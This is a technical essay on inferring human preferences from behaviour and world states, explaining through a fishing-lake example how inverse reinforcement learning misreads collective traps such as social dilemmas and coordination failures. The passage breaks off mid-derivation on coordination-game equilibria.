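# Inferring Preferences from a Shared World That Nobody Chose: Telling Endorsed States from Collective Traps

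## How people can produce a world that none of them wanted

Preference inference is the practice of estimating what people want from their behaviour or its results. Suppose a system built for this purpose observes a lake where few fish remain, yet the crews of ten boats go out every morning and fish as hard as they can. The fishers may want the lake as it is, since they made it that way and keep it that way. Or each of them may prefer a fuller lake but have no way to get one alone. Their fishing would look the same in both cases, so the system cannot tell which is true by observing it.

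Inverse reinforcement learning is the main family of methods for inferring preferences in machine learning. These methods start with behaviour and search for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function assigns each state or action a number for how much someone wants it. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, searching for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. The inverse methods assume, as Rawat and Rust (2026) spell out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that people choose actions to maximise expected reward, given their beliefs about what those actions will lead to. The largest published application that they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate which routes travellers prefer, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

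*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) extended the idea from watching people to inspecting their surroundings. If a vase is still unbroken in a room where someone has been walking around, that person probably cared about keeping it whole. The paper's premise is that such surroundings are "already optimized for what humans want". This is a reasonable starting point for one person in one room, but it is harder to apply to the lake, because no single fisher chose its condition.

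### The lake game

A game, in the technical sense, is a situation in which each person's result depends on what others do as well as on their own choice. Let each of the ten fishers choose low or high effort for the season, and let k be the number of *other* fishers who choose high effort. The payoffs are:

- low effort: 10 − k
- high effort: 12 − k

The payoffs include everything a fisher cares about in the season, including money and fatigue. Each neighbour who fishes hard lowers a fisher's payoff by 1. Fishing hard raises the fisher's own payoff by 2, whatever the neighbours do. So every fisher chooses high effort, k is 9 for each of them, and each ends up with 3. If all ten had chosen low effort, each would have had 10.

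The damage builds up through decisions that each make sense for the person making them. A fisher who switches from low to high effort gains 2, while the nine others lose 1 each, so the group is 7 worse off. If all ten switch, the group's total falls from 100 to 30.

All ten fishing hard is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which nobody gains by changing alone. If one fisher eased off while the rest carried on, that fisher's payoff would drop from 3 to 1. Everyone fishing hard is the game's only equilibrium, because in any other combination somebody is fishing lightly and could gain 2 by switching. An equilibrium may not be everyone's preferred outcome. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would each rather have company than go to their favourite. Meeting at either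 shop is an equilibrium, but one friend would prefer that they met at the other.

Moving from all-high to all-low effort makes all ten fishers better off, so it is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Fishers who switch to low effort can gain even if others don't, but at least four must switch at once. If three switch together, each still earns 3. If four do, each earns 4, and the six who keep fishing hard earn 7 each. Even then the agreement is unstable, since any one of the four could earn 6 by going back to high effort.

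### Two ways of being stuck

The lake is a social dilemma, which *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) defines as a game in which each person does better by "defecting" than by cooperating, no matter what the others do, yet everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. In one example, the authorities in Eugene, Oregon, asked residents to leave their cars at home during pollution alerts. A single car adds almost nothing to the smog, so each resident was better off driving, but they were all worse off when everyone drove.

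Dawes's conditions compare each person's payoff only with what that person would get under other choices. Other definitions add up payoffs across people. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses the "price of anarchy", the ratio of what a group gets by coordinating to what it gets when each member acts rationally alone.

For the lake, that ratio is 100 to 30, or about 3.3. A ratio of totals can be high even when some members like things as they are, so Dawes's version is the safer way to tell whether people endorse a state.

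Dawes also separates external payoffs, such as money, from what people care about overall. If 10 − k and 12 − k counted only a fisher's own takings, a fisher who minded each neighbour's loss even a quarter as much as a personal one would ease off, because the nine neighbours' losses would count for 2.25 in total, more than the 2 gained by fishing hard. Hard fishing may therefore be evidence of limited concern for the neighbours, but it is poor evidence that fishers want the lake empty.

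Goodwill and trust do not solve a social dilemma if the payoffs include everything people care about. Even if the ten fishers agree on low effort and believe one another completely, each can still earn 12 instead of 10 by fishing hard. Something has to change the incentives, such as a fine of more than 2 for high effort.

A coordination game, by contrast, has several equilibria. Each person wants to match the others, and a group can be stuck in a worse equilibrium. Anshelevich and Sekar (2018), in *Approximate Equilibrium and Incentivizing Social Coordination*, describe firms choosing where to locate. Each firm gets 1 for being in its favourite place and 1 more for every other firm that settles beside it. If ten firms are each in a different favourite town, each gets 1, and none gains by moving next to another because it would lose 1 and gain 1. If all ten are in one town, each gets at least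 9 and none wants to leave. If each firm expected the others to be in a particular town, it would go there in its own interest, without the threat of a fine.

In *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, the economist Amartya Sen (1967) distinguished two situations, which he called the isolation paradox and the assurance problem. Hammond (2008) restates them in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*. Everyone defecting is an equilibrium in both, but in the assurance problem each person does best by cooperating if everyone else cooperates.

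A small change turns the lake from one into the other. Suppose a buyer pays every fisher a premium of 3 in any season when all ten fish lightly. If the other nine choose low effort, low effort now pays 13 and high effort pays 12, so all-low becomes an equilibrium. All-high remains one too, because a fisher who eases off alone still gets 1. The ten could stay in the bad equilibrium for years even with the premium on offer. A meeting might get them out if it convinced everyone, but a fisher who expected even one holdout would do better to fish hard, because with one neighbour fishing hard, high effort pays 11 and low effort 9.

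Definitions of "social dilemma" vary. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) sets out three nested kinds, the broadest of which requires only that one stable outcome be collectively worse than another, and so includes coordination failures. The narrower sense, which excludes them, is more useful for judging a shared state because it separates cases that need new incentives from those where a shared change of expectations is enough.

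Commons usually lie towards the social dilemma end. The biologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known account of how commons are ruined, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented many that their users maintained well. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes an irrigation scheme with the same structure as the lake. If no farmer contributes, all get nothing, and if all contribute, each gets $22, but each does better by leaving the work to the others. Lock-in, where people keep using a standard or a platform because everyone else does, lies towards the coordination end. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) worry about lock-in among AI systems, because cooperation depends heavily on inherited norms and protocols, and early deployments could entrench poor ones.

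An arms race can be a social dilemma or a coordination game. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, the two-player form of the social dilemma. Each country values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone loses ground. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a coordination game with two equilibria if the race is dangerous enough, because each state would then rather hold back as long as the other does. Roussel and colleagues get both results from a single model by varying, among other things, how bad a loss of control would be compared with the prize for winning. The dispute is largely about what governments fear, so observing that they are racing is not enough to settle it.

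Verbal descriptions rarely show which game people are in either. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model match 604 strategic risks from AI to six standard games, and each risk fitted about three of them on average. The instructions encouraged multiple matches, which raises the average, but a phrase such as "arms race" can clearly describe more than one game.

### Traps and endorsed states

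A collective trap is an equilibrium in which people would prefer a feasible joint alternative but cannot reach it by acting alone. An endorsed state is one that people would keep if they could choose jointly among the feasible alternatives. The fished-out lake is a trap if the ten could in fact jointly keep their fishing effort low, whether or not the buyer's premium exists.

A trap requires more than everyone having an overwhelming reason to act as they do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives an example in which two developers choose safe or unsafe work in each round. Unsafe work yields 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while safe work yields 1 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. Unsafe work is always better for the individual, just as high effort is on the lake. But two unsafe developers get 2 each,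 while two safe ones would get 1 each, so within a single round they are not in a trap. Game theorists call this ordering of payoffs Deadlock.

The experiment adds a risk that grows with unsafe work over the whole race. Two developers who always play safe then have an expected payoff of 59 each, while two who never do have an expected payoff of 68 each multiplied by one minus the risk. Once the risk passes about 13 percent, the safe pair does better even though unsafe work still looks better in every round, so the race becomes a social dilemma.

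It matters just as much whether people can feasibly reach a better state. Dawes points out that rewards and policing cost money, sometimes more than the cooperation is worth. Suppose the fishers can hold one another to low effort only by paying for a patrol. If the patrol costs 4 each, restraint leaves them with 6, which is better than the 3 they get from the depleted lake, so the depleted lake is a trap. If it costs 8 each, restraint leaves them with only 2, so they would keep the depleted lake. People can therefore endorse a state in this sense without liking it. A cheaper patrol could later turn the endorsed state into a trap, even if the fishing stayed the same.

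The members must also prefer the *same* alternative. The friend who likes the current coffee shop less would prefer that they both move, but the other friend would be worse off, so the pair is not in a trap. A trap is impossible where one side's gain is always the other's loss, though Dafoe and colleagues think such pure conflict is rare outside board games and the like.

To judge whether an outcome is a collective trap, we also have to specify the group. A season in which ten boats run at full throttle can be a trap for the fishers but profitable for the dealer who sells them fuel.

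### Changing alone and changing together

The diagnosis rests on two comparisons that a person can make. The unilateral comparison ranks changing alone against not changing, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed. The collective comparison ranks the present state against one in which everyone changes. For the cases above, the payoffs to each person are:

| Present state | Stay as now | Change alone | Everyone changes | Verdict |
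|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake, all fishing hard | 3 | 1 | 10 | Trap (social dilemma) |
| Same lake, premium on offer | 3 | 1 | 13 | Trap (coordination game) |
| Ten firms in ten towns | 1 | 1 | 9 or 10 | Trap (coordination game) |
| Lake, patrol costing 8 each | 3 | 1 | 2 | Endorsed |
| Two unsafe developers, one round | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | Endorsed |

No one in any row would benefit from changing alone, so an observer would see people staying where they are in every case. The verdict depends on the fourth column, which describes something that has not happened.

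Real people's answers to the two comparisons can differ sharply. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with college students on the value of social media and found what they call product market traps, in which active users of a platform would prefer it not to exist. *Product market traps in social media*, a later policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports that students would pay an average of $55 to keep their own access to TikTok for four weeks while others kept theirs. The same users would pay an average of $24 to have it switched off for every user on campus, themselves included. These are students at American colleges, and other users may feel differently. But a system that had only their usage records would have had evidence that they valued TikTok, and none that they would pay to have it switched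 off for everyone.

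## Inferring preferences from the state of the world, and the error it makes on a commons

Usage records show what each person did, but a system that arrives later may find only the state that people left behind. For this case, Shah and colleagues devised an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. It works back from a single snapshot to the behaviour that could have produced it, and from that behaviour to a reward function. On a commons, the algorithm infers a preference that nobody has.

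### From a snapshot to a reward

In the vase example, Alice has been moving about the room for T time steps when her robot starts up. The robot sees the room's current state, s₀, and has to work out what Alice wants.

It begins with a full model of how the room works, called the dynamics, which gives the probability of each possible next state for any state and action. The model includes the fact that a vase breaks if someone walks into it and stays broken. Without that knowledge, an intact vase would be no evidence about Alice's preferences.

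Programmers also supply a list of features, such as the number of broken vases or whether Alice is standing on a carpet. The reward for a state is a weighted sum of its features, r(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …, so the robot must find the weights θ.

The algorithm treats Alice as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that her chance of taking an action is proportional to e^Q, where Q is the total reward she can expect if she takes it. She chooses almost at random between actions that are worth about the same to her, but nearly always takes one that is worth much more than the rest.

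For any given θ, the robot can now calculate how probable each complete past is. Many pasts end in the same state, so it adds them up:

p(s₀ | θ) = the sum of p(past | θ) over all pasts that end in s₀

The robot then searches for the θ that makes s₀ most probable. Shah and colleagues also gave it a bell-curve prior, or starting belief, about θ, which keeps the weights near zero unless the evidence supports other values.

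Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, each time choosing between two equally short paths, one of which goes through the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving all ten crossings. If keeping it whole is worth 3 to her, she avoids it about 95 percent of the time, and its chance of surviving is about 62 percent. An intact vase is about 600 times more likely if she cares.

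The dynamics determine which parts of the room are informative. If a carpet looks the same however often people walk on it, its condition is no evidence of whether Alice likes walking on it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes a pristine carpet beside a paved path. Walking would have left marks on that carpet, so its condition suggests that people deliberately went around it.

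### Tests in small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in gridworlds, simple simulated rooms made of squares. In most of them, the robot's stated task left out something Alice cared about. The robot added the inferred reward to the reward for the stated task, with a weight to balance the two. The researchers compared it with three other robots. One followed only the stated task. The other two also followed the task, but one was penalized for any change to the room's features, and the other for making states unreachable that would have stayed reachable if it had done nothing.

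| Test | Stated task only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Batteries, task fully stated | Passes | Only if penalty is small | Only if penalty is small | Passes |
| Batteries, task partly stated | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
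| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

In the first test, Alice asks the robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the shortest route. The second test adds a toy train that runs round a track. The robot penalized for change breaks the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. The robot that simulates the past puts no weight on the train's position, because no preference Alice might have would help explain it.

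In the apple test, the robot has no stated task. The basket was empty when Alice began and now holds two apples, which is enough for the robot to infer that she wants apples picked and to start picking them.

In the battery test, one of two batteries is gone and the train is still running. The robot correctly infers that Alice wants the train to run. It also wrongly infers that she dislikes having batteries, because someone who disliked them would have behaved in nearly the same way. The mistake is harmless in the test, but it matters for the lake, where people use up fish for the sake of something else.

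The algorithm fails the last test because Alice had no reason to go near the vase. The vase would be intact whatever she thought of it, so the robot gives it a weight near zero and walks through it. The robot avoids the vase if it isn't given Alice's starting position, because it then includes pasts in which the vase stood in her way in its inference.

The robot also needs to know roughly how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little, since one or two actions could serve many goals. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid, because the longer a vase has survived, the stronger the evidence that Alice protected it. But it gets worse at inferring tasks, because someone who picked only two apples in 100 time steps can't have wanted apples much. In these tests, a robot that guessed the time wrong did at worst about as well as one that had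 only the stated task.

### Larger worlds, still with one person

Adding up every possible past is feasible only in tiny worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces the full sum with a sample. The method trains one neural network to predict the most recent action and another to predict the state before it. The program alternates between the two networks to build a plausible past. It then simulates forwards from the start of that past, using its current estimate of the reward, and adjusts the estimate until the forward and backward simulations agree.

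Another network learns the features, so programmers no longer have to write them by hand. It learns them from separate data because a single observed state contains too little information. A program that tried to learn both the features and their weights from one state might assign a reward of 1 to exactly that state and 0 to every other state.

They tried this on simulated robots with realistic physics. From one snapshot of a running "cheetah", including its joint speeds, the program learned to run forwards with an average score of 4,591, against 13,236 for a robot trained on the true reward. It also learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg from a single snapshot of that pose. Simulating the past didn't always improve the score, though. For running backwards, a much simpler rule that rewards resemblance to the snapshot scored 12,443, while the full method scored only 5,730. The full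 method did better on a balancing pendulum, scoring 303 out of 1,000 against 6 for the simple rule.

Later papers use related ideas. The method in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) takes one picture of someone and infers where they are heading by tracing possible routes backwards, a technique borrowed from computer graphics. It needs about 10 sampled routes per goal, while an earlier method needed over 300,000, and its conclusions matched people's guesses in three experiments. For *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) collected arrangements of 93 kinds of household object from 72 people to test whether a robot can predict where each person would put the next item.

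In Jiang, Qian and colleagues' *ACCORD* (2026), software agents built on language models inspect their surroundings to work out what a vague request means. In one example, a user asks an agent to order the items on a checklist, but the shopping cart already holds three other things from earlier browsing. The agent should look at the cart and leave those three out, since even one person's cart isn't a reliable record of what that person wants.

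### What "already optimized" takes for granted

In each of these cases, one person is mostly responsible for the state. That people have already optimised the world for what they want is a much stronger assumption when many people have shaped it.

The inference can miss something that people want but did nothing to bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there in spite of what people do, so their algorithm would not infer that anyone wants it. The inference can also fail when people bring about something they don't want, as the fishers do.

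Rohin Shah, one of the two lead authors, remarked separately that the method might infer that people don't care what the atmosphere is made of, or even that they would like more carbon dioxide in it. His point was that evolution has fitted people to surroundings they never arranged. But the atmosphere is also a commons. Carbon dioxide has risen because billions of people drive, heat their homes and so on. If a system attributed all of this activity to one person, it would conclude that this person had worked for generations to raise the level.

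Shah lists this problem as a limitation of the method, which assumes one human when in reality there are billions with differing preferences. Lindner and colleagues add that people limit one another's options. They write that in any realistic environment "the state is a result of joint optimization by all of them", and expect that this will require new algorithms. "Joint" overstates the coordination at the lake, where the fishers optimise separately.

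In another of Shah's examples, a robot that doesn't know dust settles on vases by itself infers that Alice wants her vases dusty. Similarly, the other nine boats will empty the lake whatever any one fisher does, so a robot whose model leaves them out will infer that the fisher wanted the lake empty.

### The lake with a single chooser

We can see the size of the error by treating the ten fishers as one chooser who decides whether the lake ends up full or depleted. The only feature is the stock, which is 1 if the lake is full and 0 if it is depleted, so the reward is θ × stock. A positive θ means the chooser likes a full lake. The prior on θ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

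A full lake is worth θ and a depleted one is worth 0, so a Boltzmann-rational chooser depletes the lake with probability

P(depleted | θ) = 1 / (1 + e^θ)

The system sees a depleted lake. Its best estimate is the θ that maximises this probability multiplied by the prior or, taking logarithms and dropping a constant, the θ that maximises

−ln(1 + e^θ) − θ²/2

The slope of this expression is zero where

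θ = −e^θ / (1 + e^θ)

The only solution is θ ≈ −0.40, so the system infers that the fishers mildly prefer an empty lake, although each would gain 7 from a full one.

More evidence makes the estimate worse. If the system sees the lake depleted in ten seasons and treats each season as a separate choice, the right-hand side of the last equation becomes ten times as large, and the estimate falls to about −1.63. The same thing happens if the system counts the ten fishers as ten people who each chose an empty lake.

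Changing how rational the chooser is doesn't help either. As *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the reward affects such a chooser's behaviour only through its product with the level of rationality. A different level changes the strength of the inferred taste, but its sign stays negative for any chooser who does better than chance.

The calculation would show no sign of the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when people don't behave as the model assumes, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be their own.

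Here the method makes a false assumption about which options people had. Jeon and colleagues describe it as treating the present state as a choice from all the states that people could have produced. They warn that a robot can't observe this set of options and may get it wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts without noticing a cheaper, bigger one in dull packaging. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packets and fewer peanuts.

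On the lake, the imaginary single chooser picks between a depleted lake, worth 3 to each fisher, and a full one, worth 10. A real fisher whose neighbours are fishing hard can get only 3 or 1. The system observes the depleted lake, where each fisher gets 3, which is the most a real fisher could get in that position even though the imaginary chooser could have picked 10.

Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors into five classes and simulated each in four gridworlds. The lake belongs to the class in which the person's actual set of options and the set the robot assumes each contain options that the other lacks, and the best option is only in the robot's set. In most trials, the robot lost nothing by assuming the wrong set. But the worst losses in this class were about ten times the worst in the two classes most like it. In the extreme case, as on the lake, the robot believes that the person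 picked the worst option available and so learns the opposite of what the person wants.

If the system's model included the fact that no fisher could fill the lake alone, the depletion would not be evidence about θ, and the estimate would stay at 0. The algorithm can already account for such obstacles when the dynamics include them. It inferred almost nothing from the far-away vase because Alice had no real opportunity to break it.

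### Why a richer reward moves the error

Stock alone may be too crude a feature, since the fishers also care about their catch. A system that includes catch needn't conclude that they dislike a full lake. But if it still assumes a single chooser, it has to explain why someone who would earn more from a full lake emptied it.

It might explain this by impatience. Suppose the damage takes a season to appear, so that when everyone fishes hard, each fisher gets 12 in the first season and 3 in every later one. Restraint gives each of them 10 every season. If the chooser values each season at a fraction d of the one before, depleting the lake is the better plan when

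12 + 3d/(1 − d) > 10/(1 − d)

This is true only if d is less than 2/9. So a system that has the right payoffs and assumes a chooser who always takes the better plan must conclude that the fishers value next season at less than about 22 percent of this one. But the real fishers could be perfectly patient, because a fisher who eases off alone loses 2 now and does almost nothing for next year's lake.

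The same confusion arises in more realistic models of fishing. Conrad and Smith, in *Non-Spatial and Spatial Models in Bioeconomics*, set out the standard model of open access, in which anyone may fish. Fishing increases as long as it makes a profit, so in the long run profit falls to zero. The stock settles at c/(pq), where c is the cost of a unit of fishing effort, p is the price of fish and q is the share of the stock that one unit of effort catches. In their worked example, this is half the stock that the water could support.

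They credit the economist Anthony Scott with observing in 1955 that a sole owner would consider how this season's catch affects later ones. In their example, an owner who wanted the highest steady profit would keep the stock at three quarters of its maximum. An owner who cared nothing for the future would fish for as long as each unit of effort paid for itself, which would bring the stock down to half its maximum, the same level as under open access. (The match is exact only if boats don't get in one another's way.) A system that assumed a sole owner could therefore look at a fishery shared by patient people and infer that its owner cared nothing for the future.

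If the system holds patience fixed as well, it can still explain the depletion by inferring that the chooser is less rational. A chooser as rational as the one above, who valued a full lake 7 more than an empty one, would deplete it less than once in 1,000 times. The probability of depletion rises as rationality falls, but only to one half, when the chooser picks at random. The best fit is therefore a rationality of zero. Yet the real fishers make no mistakes, since each takes the better of the two available options every season.

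Researchers sometimes add such parameters deliberately, to see how well a wrong model can fit. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) compares a model of people with limited attention to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people notice everything. To help the ordinary method match the simulated behaviour, the paper adds an adjustable reward for crossing patches of ice, and also adjusts how random and how impatient the person is assumed to be.

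How a system explains the empty lake affects what it might do next. If it infers that the fishers like the lake empty, it may help to keep it that way. If it infers that they are impatient or irrational, it may handle the lake correctly but discount their judgement about other things, such as their savings or their health, even though they have given it no reason to.

### What the method was for

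Shah and colleagues designed their algorithm with household robots in mind, mainly to solve a different problem: a robot can violate preferences that nobody thought to state. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes a robot waiter whose only reward is for serving dishes quickly. It might track dirt across the furniture or knock over a cabinet of wine, since nobody told it not to. People have too many preferences of this kind to list, but a clean room with an intact cabinet is evidence of many of them. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) gives the example of an elaborate house of cards. A visitor who has never seen one before knows not to knock it down, because someone must have put a lot of work into it.

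Shah also did not want anyone to build a system that maximises the inferred reward. He argued that without a good model of people's mistakes, such a system can't do better than people have done, so it would mostly leave things as they are. Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that if Alice's room is messy, the inferred reward gives the robot no reason to tidy it, even if she asks. In their experiments they added the inferred reward to the specified one, but they thought that ideally the robot would notice the conflict and ask her about it.

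This answers much of the objection well. A robot that protects vases is useful even if it would be wrong about lakes. A mild error may also do little harm if people can give instructions. Suppose they ask the robot to restock the lake, and the request adds 1 to the value of a full lake. With an inferred θ of −0.40, the total is 0.60, and the robot restocks it. But after ten depleted seasons, the inferred θ is −1.63 and the total is −0.63, so the robot leaves the lake empty.

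The defence is less convincing for learning what not to do, which is supposed to be the method's strength. On the lake, the method would teach a robot not to let the fish recover. If the robot cleared a channel for boats and this let young fish in, it would count their arrival as damage. The same problem can arise on a smaller scale in homes, where four flatmates may each leave the washing-up to the others even though they all wish the kitchen were clean.

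Shah and colleagues suggested that a future version could model several people who pursue different tasks but share preferences about what should stay the same. This might help separate one person's errands from a general wish to keep vases whole. The model would still misread the lake if it assumed that each fisher could have had a full lake. All ten fishers behave alike, so their behaviour would look like strong evidence of a shared preference. The model also has to include how each fisher's options depend on what the other nine do.

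## Modelling the people as players in a game

Two families of methods let each person's options depend on what everyone else does. Inverse game theory infers payoffs that would explain how people play a game. Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning does the same for situations that change over time, as a lake does from season to season. Natarajan and colleagues extended inverse reinforcement learning to several agents in 2010, and Kuleshov and Schrijvers introduced inverse game theory in 2015.

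In the lake example, either approach avoids the single-chooser mistake by comparing what a fisher gets from high effort with what the same fisher would get from low effort if the other nine fished as before. The system then correctly infers that each fisher does better by fishing hard, and it has no reason to infer that anyone likes an empty lake.

### A set of payoffs

*Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple version of the problem. Two players choose repeatedly from a list of actions, and the system sees only which actions they take. It assumes that they are playing a Nash equilibrium and looks for payoffs under which neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

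Many different payoffs pass this test. For example, if every outcome is worth 0 to both players, neither can gain by switching, so these payoffs fit any behaviour. Earlier researchers often added a rule for picking one answer. Barbara and colleagues instead estimate the whole set of feasible payoffs. Someone who knows more about the game, such as that it is symmetric, can narrow the set later.

If all ten fishers always fish hard, the feasible set contains every game in which high effort pays each fisher at least as much as low effort when the other nine fish hard. The true payoffs of 3 for high effort and 1 for low effort qualify, but so would 3 and 2.9.

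The assumption of an exact equilibrium is also fragile. In a Nash equilibrium, people mix two actions only if both are equally good for them. If a fisher never eases off, high effort must be at least as good as low effort, but if the fisher eases off even once in a thousand seasons, the two must be equally good. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn the feasible set in every such case, because "never" and "almost never" produce nearly the same data. The set can be learned reliably if people take each action either never or with at least some minimum probability, or if the model allows them to pass up small gains.

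### People who sometimes slip

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built errors into the equilibrium itself. In a quantal response equilibrium, people pick better options more often but not always, and they expect the same of everyone else. The usual version is the logit formula, which is also the rule that Shah and colleagues used for Alice. For a fisher it is

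P(high effort) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λx))

Here x is how much more the fisher expects to get from high effort than from low effort. The precision, λ, measures how reliably people pick the better option. When λ is 0, they pick either option with equal probability, and when it is very high, they almost always pick the better one.

Suppose the system finds that the fishers choose high effort 97 percent of the time. Rearranging the formula gives

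λx = ln(0.97 / 0.03) ≈ 3.48

The true gap of 2 fits this if the precision is 1.74. But a gap of 0.35 with a precision of 10 fits equally well, as does a gap of 7 with a precision of 0.5. As with a single chooser, the data determine only the product of gap and precision, so the system can't distinguish careful people with little at stake from careless people with a lot at stake.

The logit formula is still better than exact Nash equilibrium, because it at least gets the sign of the gap right. Under exact Nash equilibrium, the 3 percent of light fishing would imply that the fishers were indifferent.

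### Separating the stakes from rationality

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, try to recover both the payoffs and the precision. Their method counts how often each player takes each action. Taking logarithms of the ratios between these frequencies turns the logit formulas into linear equations, and ordinary least squares then gives the payoffs multiplied by the precision. To separate the two, the method assumes that the overall size of the payoffs is already known.

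They tested this on simulated games in which each player had ten actions and the payoffs depended on five weights. They measured noise by "temperature", which is one divided by the precision, and set it to 2. With 10,000 observations, their method's error was 0.12. A standard method's error was 0.14 when given the correct temperature, 0.50 when given a temperature of 1, and 1.04 when given 4.

The vector of true weights had a length of 1, so the last two errors are about what halving or doubling every weight would produce. The standard method got the scale wrong but the relative sizes roughly right. Virk and colleagues found the same for their own method when it assumed the wrong scale.

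Their solution therefore replaces an assumption about rationality with one about the stakes. The missing scale matters less for judging traps, because multiplying all of a fisher's payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change which state the fisher prefers.

More seriously, the method covers only two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and such games cannot contain a trap. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation and also assumes that the precision is known. It shows that players with m and n actions provide m + n − 2 equations. If the payoffs depend on more unknown weights than that, the answer is again a set.

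### Separating self-interest from concern for others

People may also hold back, or fail to, because of how they feel about their neighbours. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, give each person i an effective reward of

Rᵢ = rᵢ + aᵢ × (the average of the other people's r)

The term rᵢ is what the person wants for themselves, and aᵢ is their level of altruism. Someone with a level of 0 ignores other people, someone with a level of 1 gives the others' average reward as much weight as their own, and someone with a negative level wants the others to do badly.

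In the lake example, let g be a fisher's personal gain from fishing hard and a be their altruism level. Each neighbour loses 1, so the average loss is 1 and the effective gap is g − a. Selfish fishers (a = 0) who gain 2 have a gap of 2. Considerate fishers with a = 1 who gain 3 have the same gap, so they fish hard just as often.

Now suppose the same people spend some seasons on a second lake, where hard fishing lowers each neighbour's payoff by 2. The gap there is g − 2a. At a precision of 1.74, selfish fishers still fish hard 97 percent of the time, but considerate ones only 85 percent. We can therefore tell which kind of people they are from how often they fish hard on the second lake.

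This example assumes the neighbours' losses are known. Villin and Dimitrakakis infer everyone's rewards at once, so they need to observe everyone in at least two groups. They prove that this works with just one more person than the game has places, provided the groups behave differently enough. The system can then recover each person's altruism exactly and their own rewards up to a constant.

In their first experiment, simulated agents played random three-player games. An error of 1 is no better than guessing. Their best method had an altruism error of 0.024 with data from all four possible groups of three, and 0.35 with the same amount of data from a single group. Their other method had an error of 0.040 with all four groups and 0.059 with one, so a single group was sometimes nearly enough. It did less well in four-player games. Two existing methods, given data from one group, had errors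 of 0.86 and 3.3.

The second experiment had three slightly antisocial simulated chefs who worked in pairs. The researchers replaced one chef with an AI partner that used the inferred rewards and could be set to any level of altruism. They measured how far the other chef's results fell from what a partner with perfect knowledge would have achieved. The error was 0.025 if the system had seen all three pairs, and 0.33 if it had seen only one.

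An existing method called MAMQL had an error of 0.45. When the researchers raised the intended altruism of an agent using it, the other chef did no better and sometimes did worse, because the agent was trying to help with the wrong thing. A system that misreads why people fish a lake hard could likewise fail to help them or leave them worse off.

All of these agents were simulated, and the model assumes that each agent knows what the others want and is equally altruistic towards all of them. Real people often care more about their friends than about strangers. Villin and Dimitrakakis say that data from several groups often arise naturally, which is plausible for work shifts or sports teams. It is less plausible for the largest commons, such as the atmosphere, because nobody can observe the same people sharing a different one.

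### One set of payoffs, several equilibria

Villin and Dimitrakakis also write that quantal response equilibria, unlike Nash equilibria, are "unique for a given reward function". McKelvey and Palfrey proved the weaker result that at least one such equilibrium always exists, and that in almost every game the logit version selects one Nash equilibrium as errors shrink to zero. These results allow several equilibria at any given level of error. After explaining why an equilibrium must exist, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey add in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (2018) that "uniqueness is another story".

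The claim is true for the games that Virk and Liao study, where one side's gain is the other's loss. It is also true on the lake, because the gap is 2 whatever the others do. But it is not true of social dilemmas in general. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) describes prisoner's dilemmas that have several logit equilibria but only one Nash equilibrium.

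Coordination games are the most important exception. Suppose two people each choose standard A or standard B, and each gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If each chooses A with probability p, then A is worth 2p − 1 more than B, so an equilibrium requires

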